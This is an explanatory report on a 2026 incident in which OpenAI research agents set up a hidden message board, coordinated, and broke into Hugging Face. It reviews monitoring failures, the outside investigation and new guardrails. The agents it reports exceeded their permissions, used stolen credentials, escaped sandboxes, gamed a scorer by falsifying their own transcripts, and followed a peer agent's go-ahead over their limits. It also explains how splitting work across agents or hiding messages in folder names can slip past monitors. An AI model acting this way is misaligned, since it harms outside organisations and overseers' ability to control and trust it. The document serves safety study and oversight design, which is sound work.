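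*Thought virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) examines subliminal prompting, in which text influences a model through hidden associations instead of its apparent meaning. Anderson considers this much harder to filter or monitor than an openly stated idea. The July incident can be explained without it, because the agents openly asked one another for help, gave orders and argued.

Agents can also go wrong together without influencing one another. Anderson describes how a feature of a shared environment can affect many agents in the same way. The impossible tasks in ExploitGym probably worked this way, since they gave many copies of one model the same reason to cheat and a shared store to search. This would explain why agents invented message boards independently, but not why later agents repeated a particular mistake about the scorer.

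### Would such groups become more ambitious?

The July group's goal was to pass a test, which is modest for a group capable of breaking into a company. Anderson argues that future rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, and gives three reasons.

First, an agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power, skill and access than one with a modest goal, so it is more likely to get stuck alone and look for other agents to help. Second, goals may drift within the group. An agent that acquires a more ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others, so that goal may spread further than the rest. Finally, if developers or accidents keep shutting groups down, the groups that survive will tend to be the most persistent and best hidden. Anderson expects those groups to be more ambitious too.

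The July evidence supports only part of this argument, as Anderson acknowledges. Agents did mostly look for others after getting stuck, but they were usually stuck because their tasks were broken, not because their goals were ambitious. Anderson expects this to change as agents become more capable, since ordinary difficulties will no longer stop them. But more capable agents would still get stuck on impossible tasks, so broken tests could keep producing rogue groups with modest goals.

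The incident is evidence against drift, at least over a few days. The agents acquired more and more access, and some aimed to increase the collective's general abilities, but the group stayed focused on the test. *Mind Viruses* found that misaligned ideas had difficulty spreading, which is also evidence against drift. However, Anderson's argument concerns how hard agents try to spread a goal as well as how readily others accept it. An unattractive goal could still spread if its supporters were persistent enough.

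Anderson argues for selection by pointing out that agents created a new message board after OpenAI erased the first. This shows that the behaviour could survive the loss of a board, but it does not show that more ambitious groups are more likely to survive. Testing that would require comparing several groups with different goals. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned to use message boards during training, so new agents could start one without any connection to the old group.

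Anderson also suggests that accounts of the incident will enter later models' training data, which could make similar groups more likely. He does not expect a large effect from one incident.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether the group changed what agents were willing to do by giving many copies of one model the same impossible task in a sealed replica of the July environment, including an imitation of Hugging Face. They would randomly assign each copy to one of four conditions.

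| Condition | What the agent has |
|---|---|
| Alone | The task and its usual tools |
| Alone with the means | Also stolen credentials, a working method of attack and the mistaken account of the scorer, with no sign of other agents |
| Apparent peers | The same material, plus scripted messages saying that other agents are already taking part |
| Real group | The same material and a message board shared with real agents |

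The most important comparison is between the second and third conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of agents attack when alone, 50% when they also have the means, and 52% when they believe that peers are taking part. Then the group would have contributed mainly methods and information. If the figures were 5%, 10% and 60%, the peers' example would account for most of the increase. The fourth condition would show what real discussion, persuasion and division of labour add.

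Random assignment would remove the selection that makes the July figures hard to interpret, because agents would not have to search for a board to see one. The researchers should also include agents with solvable tasks. If messages from peers persuaded those agents to join an attack, an earlier wish to cheat would be a much less convincing explanation.

Scripted messages would also keep the cost down, since each agent would count as a separate run. With 100 agents in each condition, a difference between 40% and 60% would be clear, but the fourth condition would require many separate groups. The researchers would probably need a different model, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted IM1. GPT-5.6 Sol would be an obvious choice, although a smaller share of its agents joined the attack.

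A different experiment would test whether collaboration training caused the communication. OpenAI could train two copies of a model with the same shared storage, but give only one copy tasks that use the collaboration tool. If both copies learned to leave notes for other agents, the tool would not be needed to explain the behaviour.

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (October 2026) tested a related kind of influence. The experiment let a model with misaligned instructions write to a memory that carried over to a later session. Across the ten models tested fully, misaligned actions occurred in the later session in 58% of runs, ranging from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The overall rate was 18% when the instructions described misaligned values but no specific objective.

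Text from one session can therefore pass misbehaviour on to another, as a note on a message board might. But the researchers made the first session misaligned on purpose, and the second session received the text as its own memory. An agent may trust its own memory more than a message from a stranger, so the experiment does not show how many of OpenAI's agents changed their minds because of what they read on the board.

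## What monitoring and investigation detected and missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. Staff saw the message board in May, traced it to a particular test in June, and erased it in July while repairing something else.

### Warnings before the intrusion

Agents' behaviour in May already resembled the July intrusion. On 13 May, the day after the first known note, an agent searched Hugging Face for a missing file using a login token that a user had accidentally made public. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through a flaw in the shared software store, partly with information from the board. That day, agents in an unrelated research run found six more exposed tokens, and one of them built a small relay for web traffic on Hugging Face's service. OpenAI has no evidence that the relay was connected to the July intrusion, but in both months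 agents used the same kind of credential against the same company.

Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not explain what the team did next.

On 27 June, a security tool detected a program scanning the research network for open connections. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of the store the day before, and they kept it for another week.

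Better detection alone would not have helped, because the tool had worked and the responders' diagnosis was largely correct. The staff may have found the activity easy to excuse because ExploitGym is meant to produce hacking.

When the store failed on 4 July, responders treated the problem as a security fault. They found an unauthorised administrator account, blocked the vulnerable routes and reported the flaw to JFrog, the store's developer. These steps were sensible but did not address the agents' readiness to look for one another. The leaders in charge still did not know about the board, although the responders to the June alert had identified it eight days earlier.

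OpenAI's monitoring never detected the attack on Hugging Face. An alert on 19 July about later activity inside OpenAI's own systems eventually led staff to the attack. The alert came eight days after agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledged only that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, which is a weaker claim than The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

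### The claim of a day's warning

A chain-of-thought monitor reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI already had such monitors but had used them mainly on its staff's coding agents, not on research runs such as the July tests. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company now examines the reasoning of agents in training much more closely. OpenAI claims its current system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

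This is plausible, because the agents were not subtle. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the board. There was also plenty of time, since the main board opened about 54 hours before agents first obtained data from Hugging Face. A monitor that missed the first 29 hours could still have given a day's warning.

On the morning of 9 July, about 44 hours before the Hugging Face breach, agents took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. A warning one day before the breach might have come too late for this customer, but OpenAI does not say exactly when its monitor would have raised the alarm.

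Hindsight is the larger difficulty in testing the current monitors on the July records. OpenAI says it used what it learned from the incident to make its reviews of past runs better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the current monitors include the same improvements, a good result would be weak evidence that they can detect new cases. A monitor might, for example, recognise words that the July agents happened to use and miss a group that used different ones.

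The claim also doesn't account for false alarms, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate. Suppose 20,000 agents are running and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of those that have done nothing unusual. Three hours after the main board opened, 53 agents had posted on it. Even if the monitor caught all 53, they would make up only about a fifth of roughly 250 alerts. Many of the others might concern ordinary cheating, which staff see often.

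The same problem affects two of OpenAI's other retrospective tests. The company applied its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, to some of the July runs. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run, but OpenAI does not report how many harmless actions it would also have flagged. OpenAI also says that the filters on its products would have classed the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe. This is even weaker evidence, because ExploitGym asks agents to break into programs, so the filters would presumably have flagged even an agent that obeyed every rule.

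For a fairer test, OpenAI could build a monitor using only records from before July, then run it on the July agents. It could also try the monitor on another developer's incident. In either case, it should mix the records with ordinary runs and send the alerts to responders who do not know which are real. The last step matters because in June the alert reached people who understood much of what was happening and let the test continue.

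### Signs that a group is forming

In July, a single agent's record often contained enough evidence to raise an alarm, but it gave little idea of the scale of the problem. Responders who received 1,200 separate alerts about cheating might not have realized that they were all part of one large problem.

More careful agents could be harder to catch if monitors check each agent separately, because the agents can divide the work among themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that installing a package, looking up a credential and sending a request out of the network each look ordinary, and it advises monitoring the whole sequence. If three agents took one step each, no single agent's record would contain that sequence.

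A group-level monitor has to link the runs by matching each message to the agents that wrote and read it. Wijk and colleagues did this after the event, and their experience suggests that the records must be nearly complete. On their second visit to OpenAI, their records covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and they remained very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They also thought at first that "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, but learned from fuller records that it was part of an agent's name.

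The monitor should also look for meaningful text in unexpected places. The July agents wrote their messages as folder names in a part of the store that normally held copies of software. That part contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it. The investigators' initial inspection suggested that fewer than 5% of the non-message entries came from legitimate use. A program that compared new folder names with the usual ones could probably have found the board without reading any agent's reasoning.

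Such a monitor would have to cover many places. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the store, but agents also used other parts of the store, an outside file service and datasets on Hugging Face. Most of the files they shared were compressed, so the monitor would also need to detect unusual data that it could not read directly.

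Repeated use of one resource is easier to measure. By the evening of 9 July, less than a day after the main board opened, a list of its top-level folders took up 14 megabytes. But heavy traffic can have an innocent cause, since thousands of agents that start work at the same time may all install software at once. A useful monitor would compare the traffic with what the agents' tasks require.

Sudden similarity between plans is another warning sign. Agents that were attacking different programs had no obvious reason to be interested in the same company, but on 11 July hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face within hours. Similarity alone is weak evidence of contact because copies of one model often act alike. Running isolated copies on the same tasks would show how much similarity to expect without contact. Timing can also help distinguish the two. If an agent reads an odd folder name and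 adopts the plan written there minutes later, it probably didn't think of the plan independently.

### Six days with the records

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and worked mainly with two sets of records. The first was a copy of the main message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files, and after reassembling them they identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions.

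OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators warned that these probably covered only a minority of the activity, and OpenAI checked and estimated the share at roughly 30%. The company then searched for any agent that had mentioned the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

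To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find who had written each one. For 93, they found the exact action that produced the message. For another six, they found the agent, or an agent whose program had probably sent the message, but not the action. They could not trace the last message at all.

The investigators concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample supports a share above 95% better than it supports one well above 95%. If the true share were exactly 95%, a sample of 100 would contain at most one untraceable message about 4% of the time. Many transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated that the transcripts recorded a smaller share of the activity, a bit over 90%. The method also cannot find agents that read the board without writing on it, or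 messages that agents sent elsewhere.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore had AI agents, mostly running on GPT-5.6 Sol, search the full set for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to alert a human, and then read selected passages themselves. OpenAI provided the model time for free, worth about $400,000 or roughly $300 per transcript. The AI agents' reports came to well over a thousand pages, so the investigators could not check everything in them either.

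The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had looked at a clock. In a test on known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but one was off by about nine hours. An error that large could reverse the apparent order of two discoveries and make it look as if one agent had copied another.

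### Gaps and falsified entries

The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, but the investigators had only one transcript from before 7 July and could not check OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June. The agreement also excluded how well the safeguards worked, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and the break-in to OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

Some records from the period were incomplete. Agents' computers sometimes restarted and erased recent activity, removing an estimated 3–4% of the record of what agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts ended too early. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator control of the store, so agents could have altered the board before it was copied. The investigators think this unlikely because they saw no agent succeed in deleting a message and little reason for agents to try.

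Agents had also falsified parts of their own transcripts. The investigators found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed some cases they already knew about. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. The investigators discovered the falsification only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed it.

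OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of agents' actions affected the logs that its graders or monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if the monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI meant attempts to change entries after the event, which the investigators never saw succeed. Otherwise, a monitor that relied on the recorded results could be misled. Checking the agents' reasoning would then be valuable, because they often discussed the falsification openly in it.

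### A participant as an analyst

The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI agent, asked to review the case, suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

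The analysis also contained ordinary mistakes. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. They believe a capable human with enough time would have made fewer errors, though nobody could have done the work by hand in six days.

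These weaknesses matter much more for the finding that only three to six agents considered alerting a human than for the number of messages on the board, which hardly depends on the model's judgement. The finding about alerts depends heavily on that judgement, because a search that missed such cases would give the same result as a group in which they were rare. Repeating the analysis with another developer's model, and having people read a random sample in full, would help reveal errors that come from one model's habits or biases.

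### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI could redact the report, decided which dates the investigation covered, and agreed on the questions in advance. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 word for word, so readers must rely on paraphrases of the rest. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

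The strongest reason for doubt is that the investigators will need the company's goodwill next time. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research. They acknowledge that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. They stand by their conclusions, but a developer that can choose whether to admit investigators has leverage over them even if it never threatens to refuse access.

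The investigators also appear not to have simply repeated OpenAI's views. The company gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice after they complained of incomplete data. In their final report, they disagree with OpenAI about the main motive for the attack and include the awkward finding about falsified entries. Their work is best treated as a serious outside analysis of evidence that OpenAI selected, not as an independent inquiry into OpenAI.

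METR had already proposed a more thorough approach. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that METR wants developers to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. In May 2026, METR had documented 44 cases in which developers' agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The table compares METR's proposal with the August investigation.

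| | METR's proposal | Investigation of the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site |
| Models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol but not to IM1 |
| Records | Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, almost all from 7–13 July |
| Training | Search the training data for the causes and for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
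| Remedies | Judge whether the planned fixes address the causes | Outside the agreed scope |

METR would also like investigators to be able to train models without particular parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. This could test OpenAI's theory about collaboration training, for example, but it would be expensive and would require the company to share some of its most valuable secrets. METR suggests that a narrower first investigation could publish the basic facts sooner. The August report did this well, but a quick investigation should not replace the longer one.

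As The Decoder describes it, METR's proposal is addressed to AI companies, so a developer could still refuse an investigation unless governments made such inquiries compulsory. After a plane crash in the United States, by contrast, a public agency investigates whether or not the airline invites it.

### How readable the reasoning remains

Both the investigation and OpenAI's claim of a day's warning depend on models writing down their reasoning in a form others can understand. The July agents mostly did this, and OpenAI found them "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that planned to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer and found none.

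The agents may have been this open because they did not expect the scorer to read their reasoning. One wondered whether its reasoning was logged at all. OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning, and the investigators suggest that this attitude may come from that practice. A model punished in training for writing about cheating might learn to cheat without writing about it. Agents might also become more guarded if they knew a monitor was reading their reasoning.

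The agents' writing was readable but hard to understand, with clipped phrases full of private names and abbreviations. The investigators found many passages hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context, and in some of the passages they paraphrased, they marked parts whose meaning they could not determine. A responder with 30 minutes to judge an alert would have much less context.

This evidence comes from only two models, IM1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is weak evidence about their successors. Developers could measure readability again for each new model by having some agents carry out known forbidden actions in a sealed test and counting how often a monitor identifies them from the reasoning alone. If the detection rate fell, developers would learn that the monitor was becoming less useful before they had to rely on it in a real incident.

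## Guardrails within one organisation

In June 2026, OpenAI's staff identified the agents' message board and let the test continue, so better monitoring alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. As well as monitoring agents, OpenAI and Anthropic have since adopted measures to try to keep them apart, remove their reasons to cheat, and decide in advance who can stop them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in RL training of the company's latest models intended for release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training tasks. It did so after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three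 incidents. A mistake in an outside tester's setup had left those models connected to the internet.

### Separate workloads and limited permissions

The July agents needed a shared place to write before they could cooperate, and OpenAI's software store gave them one. The store also had its own internet connection for downloading packages, and agents exploited flaws to make it send requests on their behalf. Blocking the agents' direct connections therefore did not isolate them.

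OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in an isolated virtual machine. One set of network controls surrounds the virtual machine, and an independent set surrounds the group of computers it runs on. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that different jobs share.

Two barriers are much better than one only if agents cannot tell one another how to get past them, so separating agents from one another makes every other barrier more effective. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a 1% chance of breaking out of the virtual machine and an independent 1% chance of getting past the outer controls. About 200 will break out of the virtual machine, and about two of those will also get past the outer controls. If one of the 200 can tell the other agents how it broke out, all 20,000 can do the same, and about 200 will then get past the outer controls without further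 help.

Limiting what an account can access, and for how long, reduces the damage when a barrier fails. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research jobs in July and has since reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account keeps even when it doesn't need them. Anthropic has cut the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights or customer data. Its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default, and its internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate.

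Anthropic acknowledges that its tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards to start with an escape drill. The model first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to get out, under close human supervision and without internet access. It is told to stop and report if it succeeds. The drill is a sensible check, but with only one agent it would not reveal whether several agents could find one another.

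### Solvable tasks and clear limits

Containment does not remove an agent's incentive to escape. In July, much of that incentive came from tasks with no honest solution, and training had taught the agents to persist. OpenAI is therefore expanding its use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Suppose an agent earns one point for success and nothing for failure. On an impossible task, an honest agent earns zero, while a cheat that works once in 20 attempts earns 0.05 points on average, so training reinforces the cheating. If the grader gives 0.3 points for correctly reporting that the task is impossible, reporting earns more than cheating. But if the grader also gives 0.3 points for abandoning a task that is merely hard, an agent with a 20% chance of solving it honestly earns more on average by giving up.

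The grader therefore needs a list of the impossible tasks. In ExploitGym, the test behind the July incident, nobody knew exactly which tasks were impossible. Anthropic asks testers to confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable in principle, which avoids the problem but takes time.

Anthropic had already found many faults in its own training environments. In April, it froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use.

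Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, to test whether such flaws matter. It then put the model in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, with another language model imitating the tools' responses. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much.

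The comparison with the model's earlier version is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause this kind of behaviour. It does not establish how much of the July behaviour came from rewarded cheating, because Anthropic concentrated flawed environments that ordinary training would mix with sound ones. Anthropic also doesn't claim that cheating in training is the only cause.

Clear instructions should help as well. Anthropic had told the models in its three incidents that they had no internet access, so they may have believed that the real systems they found were part of a simulation. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". Unlike the old wording, the new instruction still holds if a misconfigured sandbox gives the model internet access.

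### Whose instructions count

An agent that has learned to respect limits can still abandon them when another agent tells it to. OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that this was outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

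OpenAI is building training environments to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their task and permissions when they encounter new tools, exposed passwords or persuasive peers. It has not published results from this training, so it is unclear how well it works.

The training needs to teach agents to distinguish information from permission. An agent that learns from a colleague that a file has moved should usually look in the new place. If the same colleague says the agent may open somebody else's private files, the agent should check with a person who can grant access. Teaching agents to distrust their colleagues in general is no substitute, because Anthropic's group experiments suggested that this would make them worse at pooling information.

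Digital signatures like those the July agents adopted would solve only part of the problem, because an agent can sign an instruction it has no authority to give. An official collaboration tool could attach each agent's permissions to its messages and reject any instruction that exceeds them, so safety would not depend entirely on the recipient's judgement.

### Monitoring and its speed

Before the July incident, OpenAI had learned that long-running agents need different monitoring. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal trial in which a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI had not extended such protections to the ExploitGym tests.

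In the expanded system, small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's written reasoning and full sequence of actions. This saves money because the expensive investigators read only part of the output, but monitoring still adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

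OpenAI's requirements are stricter for more capable models. It requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools in RL training or evaluations. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its next line of models, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links its safeguards to what its models can do. It therefore requires monitoring whenever an Astra-class model uses tools for any purpose. Work involving Astra or specialised cybersecurity models must also meet the company's strictest security standards.

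The Sol rule would have covered the July tests, since OpenAI describes IM1 as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI now also tests models' alignment throughout development, including models that, like IM1, it never intends to release.

When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to send this alert within 30 minutes of detection. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, so the whole process could take up to an hour.

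A response that took an hour would have been too slow to prevent the first theft from Hugging Face, but fast enough to prevent most of the attack. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious file to the site at 04:35 UTC. Three minutes later, one of Hugging Face's servers opened the file and revealed confidential data, and by 05:04 the company's credentials were on the message board. An hour-long response that began with the upload would have stopped the agents at 05:35, almost 12 hours before they first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

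Anthropic's system can act sooner because it blocks a flagged action before it happens. A classifier checks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to probe aggressively or escape a test environment. When it flags an action, the system also ends the task and alerts a person. If a similar system had recognised the malicious upload, it could have stopped the theft as well. But a mistaken block ends legitimate work, and permitted actions are hard to distinguish from forbidden ones in a test that asks agents to hack something. Anthropic recommends giving the monitor the exact targets and actions that the test permits.

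Automated monitors can also misinterpret text. But a monitor only needs to detect that something is wrong, which is easier than explaining what hundreds of agents were trying to do. The errors in the outside investigators' AI-assisted analysis therefore cast less doubt on chain-of-thought monitoring than Fortune (2026) argues. More seriously, a monitor may miss the same problems that the agents miss. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from a different family.

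### Authority to stop a run

The responders in June had a largely correct diagnosis, but no rule required them to act on it. Under OpenAI's new procedure, a severe alert pauses the activity unless responders can show that the alert is false. They no longer need to prove that the alert is dangerous enough to justify stopping.

Whether this would have stopped the June test depends on how OpenAI had classified the alert. The company is developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. The June activity involved both. But if responders had treated the alert as minor, the 30-minute rule would not have applied.

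OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must respond, who can pause or end an activity, and who can approve restarting it. Having different people make the last two decisions could help, since those whose work has been stopped have a reason to restart it quickly.

Stopping one agent may achieve little if its methods remain available to the others. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt every evaluation using a particular type of agent or task. It is also working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert, and eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. Responders would still need to save the contents of any shared storage and then clear it. Otherwise, agents in the next run could find the previous group's instructions, as they did in July.

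### The hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI created a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The company reports that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products instead of the simpler instructions used in research.

OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary and cites no outside replication. The August report by METR and Redwood did not cover safeguards, so it provides no check on the result. OpenAI's description of the test is inconsistent. It refers to ChatGPT's software in one place and to the software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, in another. OpenAI does not give the rate before the reduction or say whether the agents in the test could contact one another.

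A hundredfold reduction in each agent's chance of using a forbidden shortcut would be valuable, but it would not make large groups safe. With 1,200 independent agents, cutting that chance from 0.1% to 0.001% would lower the chance that at least one of them uses a shortcut from 70% to about 1.2%. With 120,000 agents at the lower rate, the chance would be 70% again.

OpenAI could adopt some of these protections even in tests of maximum capability. Such tests have to run without filters that block hacking, but telling an agent to attack only its assigned target need not make it worse at attacking that target. For this reason, Anthropic's guidance requires every test prompt to state what is allowed.

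### The September pause

Less than a month after OpenAI published its plan, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models.

Early coverage linked the pause to different events. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing problems from the summer. In one, agents had found developer keys for a Department of Education service. In another, they had copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*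 quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause must therefore have started around 20 September, five days before the disclosure, which supports the later account.

The September escape is better evidence about the August measures than the government incidents are, because it happened after OpenAI had begun to introduce them. OpenAI said it aimed to ensure that no single failure would give an agent internet access. If one configuration error was enough, a second barrier was either missing or ineffective. OpenAI had warned that many of its research jobs had not yet moved to the new system, so the escape may be due more to incomplete adoption than to a flawed design.

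OpenAI's response to incidents seems to have improved more than its containment of agents. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked another company for days without its knowledge. In September, by its own account, OpenAI contained the problem and stopped its most advanced training while it looked for other problems.

OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from the strengthened environments. Some got out of their sandboxes and reached other systems and the internet through misconfigured services and previously unknown software flaws. The exercise also revealed ways for agents on supposedly isolated tasks to contact one another. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before training resumed. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the new approach as "an offline world".

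OpenAI regards the exercise as partly reassuring because it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that would take effort to exploit, and the July agents spent days on work of that kind.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

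By then, OpenAI's review of its models' past activity had led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The number of incidents may be smaller, since one incident can affect many organisations, but the figure still makes OpenAI's description of July as an "outlier scenario" harder to accept without qualification. The August measures were worthwhile but insufficient by late September, and no outsider has confirmed that the October version is sufficient.

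### When agents that accept correction form a group

Some guardrails depend on agents' willingness to ask before they act. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people oversee, correct or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even if each agent is corrigible on its own.

Their model starts with one agent that can act immediately, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The agent does not know the true value of its action, u, but believes that it follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Switching off is worth zero. If the agent waits, the person sees the true value and approves the action with probability

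e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1).

The number β measures how prone the person is to mistakes. With β at 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 3 about 95% of the time. Waiting helps because the person will probably block a harmful action, but it has a cost because the person sometimes blocks a good one. Agrawal and colleagues show that the agent is willing to wait exactly when

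|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

In other words, an uncertain agent asks, while a sufficiently confident one doesn't.

In an example with invented numbers, one agent plans to move a shop's customer records to a new system and another plans to redirect payments there. Each estimates that its own step would be worth 1 on average if the other agent did nothing, with a standard deviation of 2. If β is 1, the limit is 2² / 2 = 2. Since 1 is below 2, either agent would wait for approval if it were alone.

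Now suppose that completing both steps is worth 2 more than the sum of their separate values. If one agent expects the other to go ahead, its own step adds 1 + 2 = 3 on average. This exceeds the limit of 2, so it acts without asking. The other agent can reason the same way. Both going ahead is then a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent expects to do better by changing only its own choice.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility carries over to the group when the values of the agents' actions add up. They call this result "knife-edge" because it failed in several other cases they examined. All the agents and the person in the model receive the same payoff, so none of them has bad intentions.

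The result shows that this can happen but not how often. It also depends on the overseer making mistakes. In the example, the agents would have no reason to avoid asking an overseer who never blocked a good action. There is also no evidence that the July agents reasoned this way. But a developer whose tests show that one agent waits for approval cannot assume that two will. It would be safer for people to approve the combined plan instead of each step, and to be able to stop the agents without the agents' consent.

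### What training can teach by accident

Training could make agents more reliable in groups, but each obvious method can also encourage undesirable behaviour. Anderson describes this problem for three kinds of training.

Agents that learn to cooperate may also learn to put the group's goals before their own instructions. OpenAI suspects that its collaboration training contributed to the July message board in this way. When agents have a limited number of tokens, cooperative training can also reward short messages, which people may find harder to read.

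A developer could instead reward each agent for its own contribution to a shared task. Agents might then claim credit for others' work, or hide useful findings so that no other agent could take them. Competitive training could also teach agents to exploit or sabotage one another. Anthropic dropped its business training for Opus 4.8 for a similar reason. Anderson adds that agents trained to resist exploitation may become more attached to their current goals and less willing to accept correction. Agents trained to distrust unauthorised instructions might also distrust and resist a legitimate order to stop.

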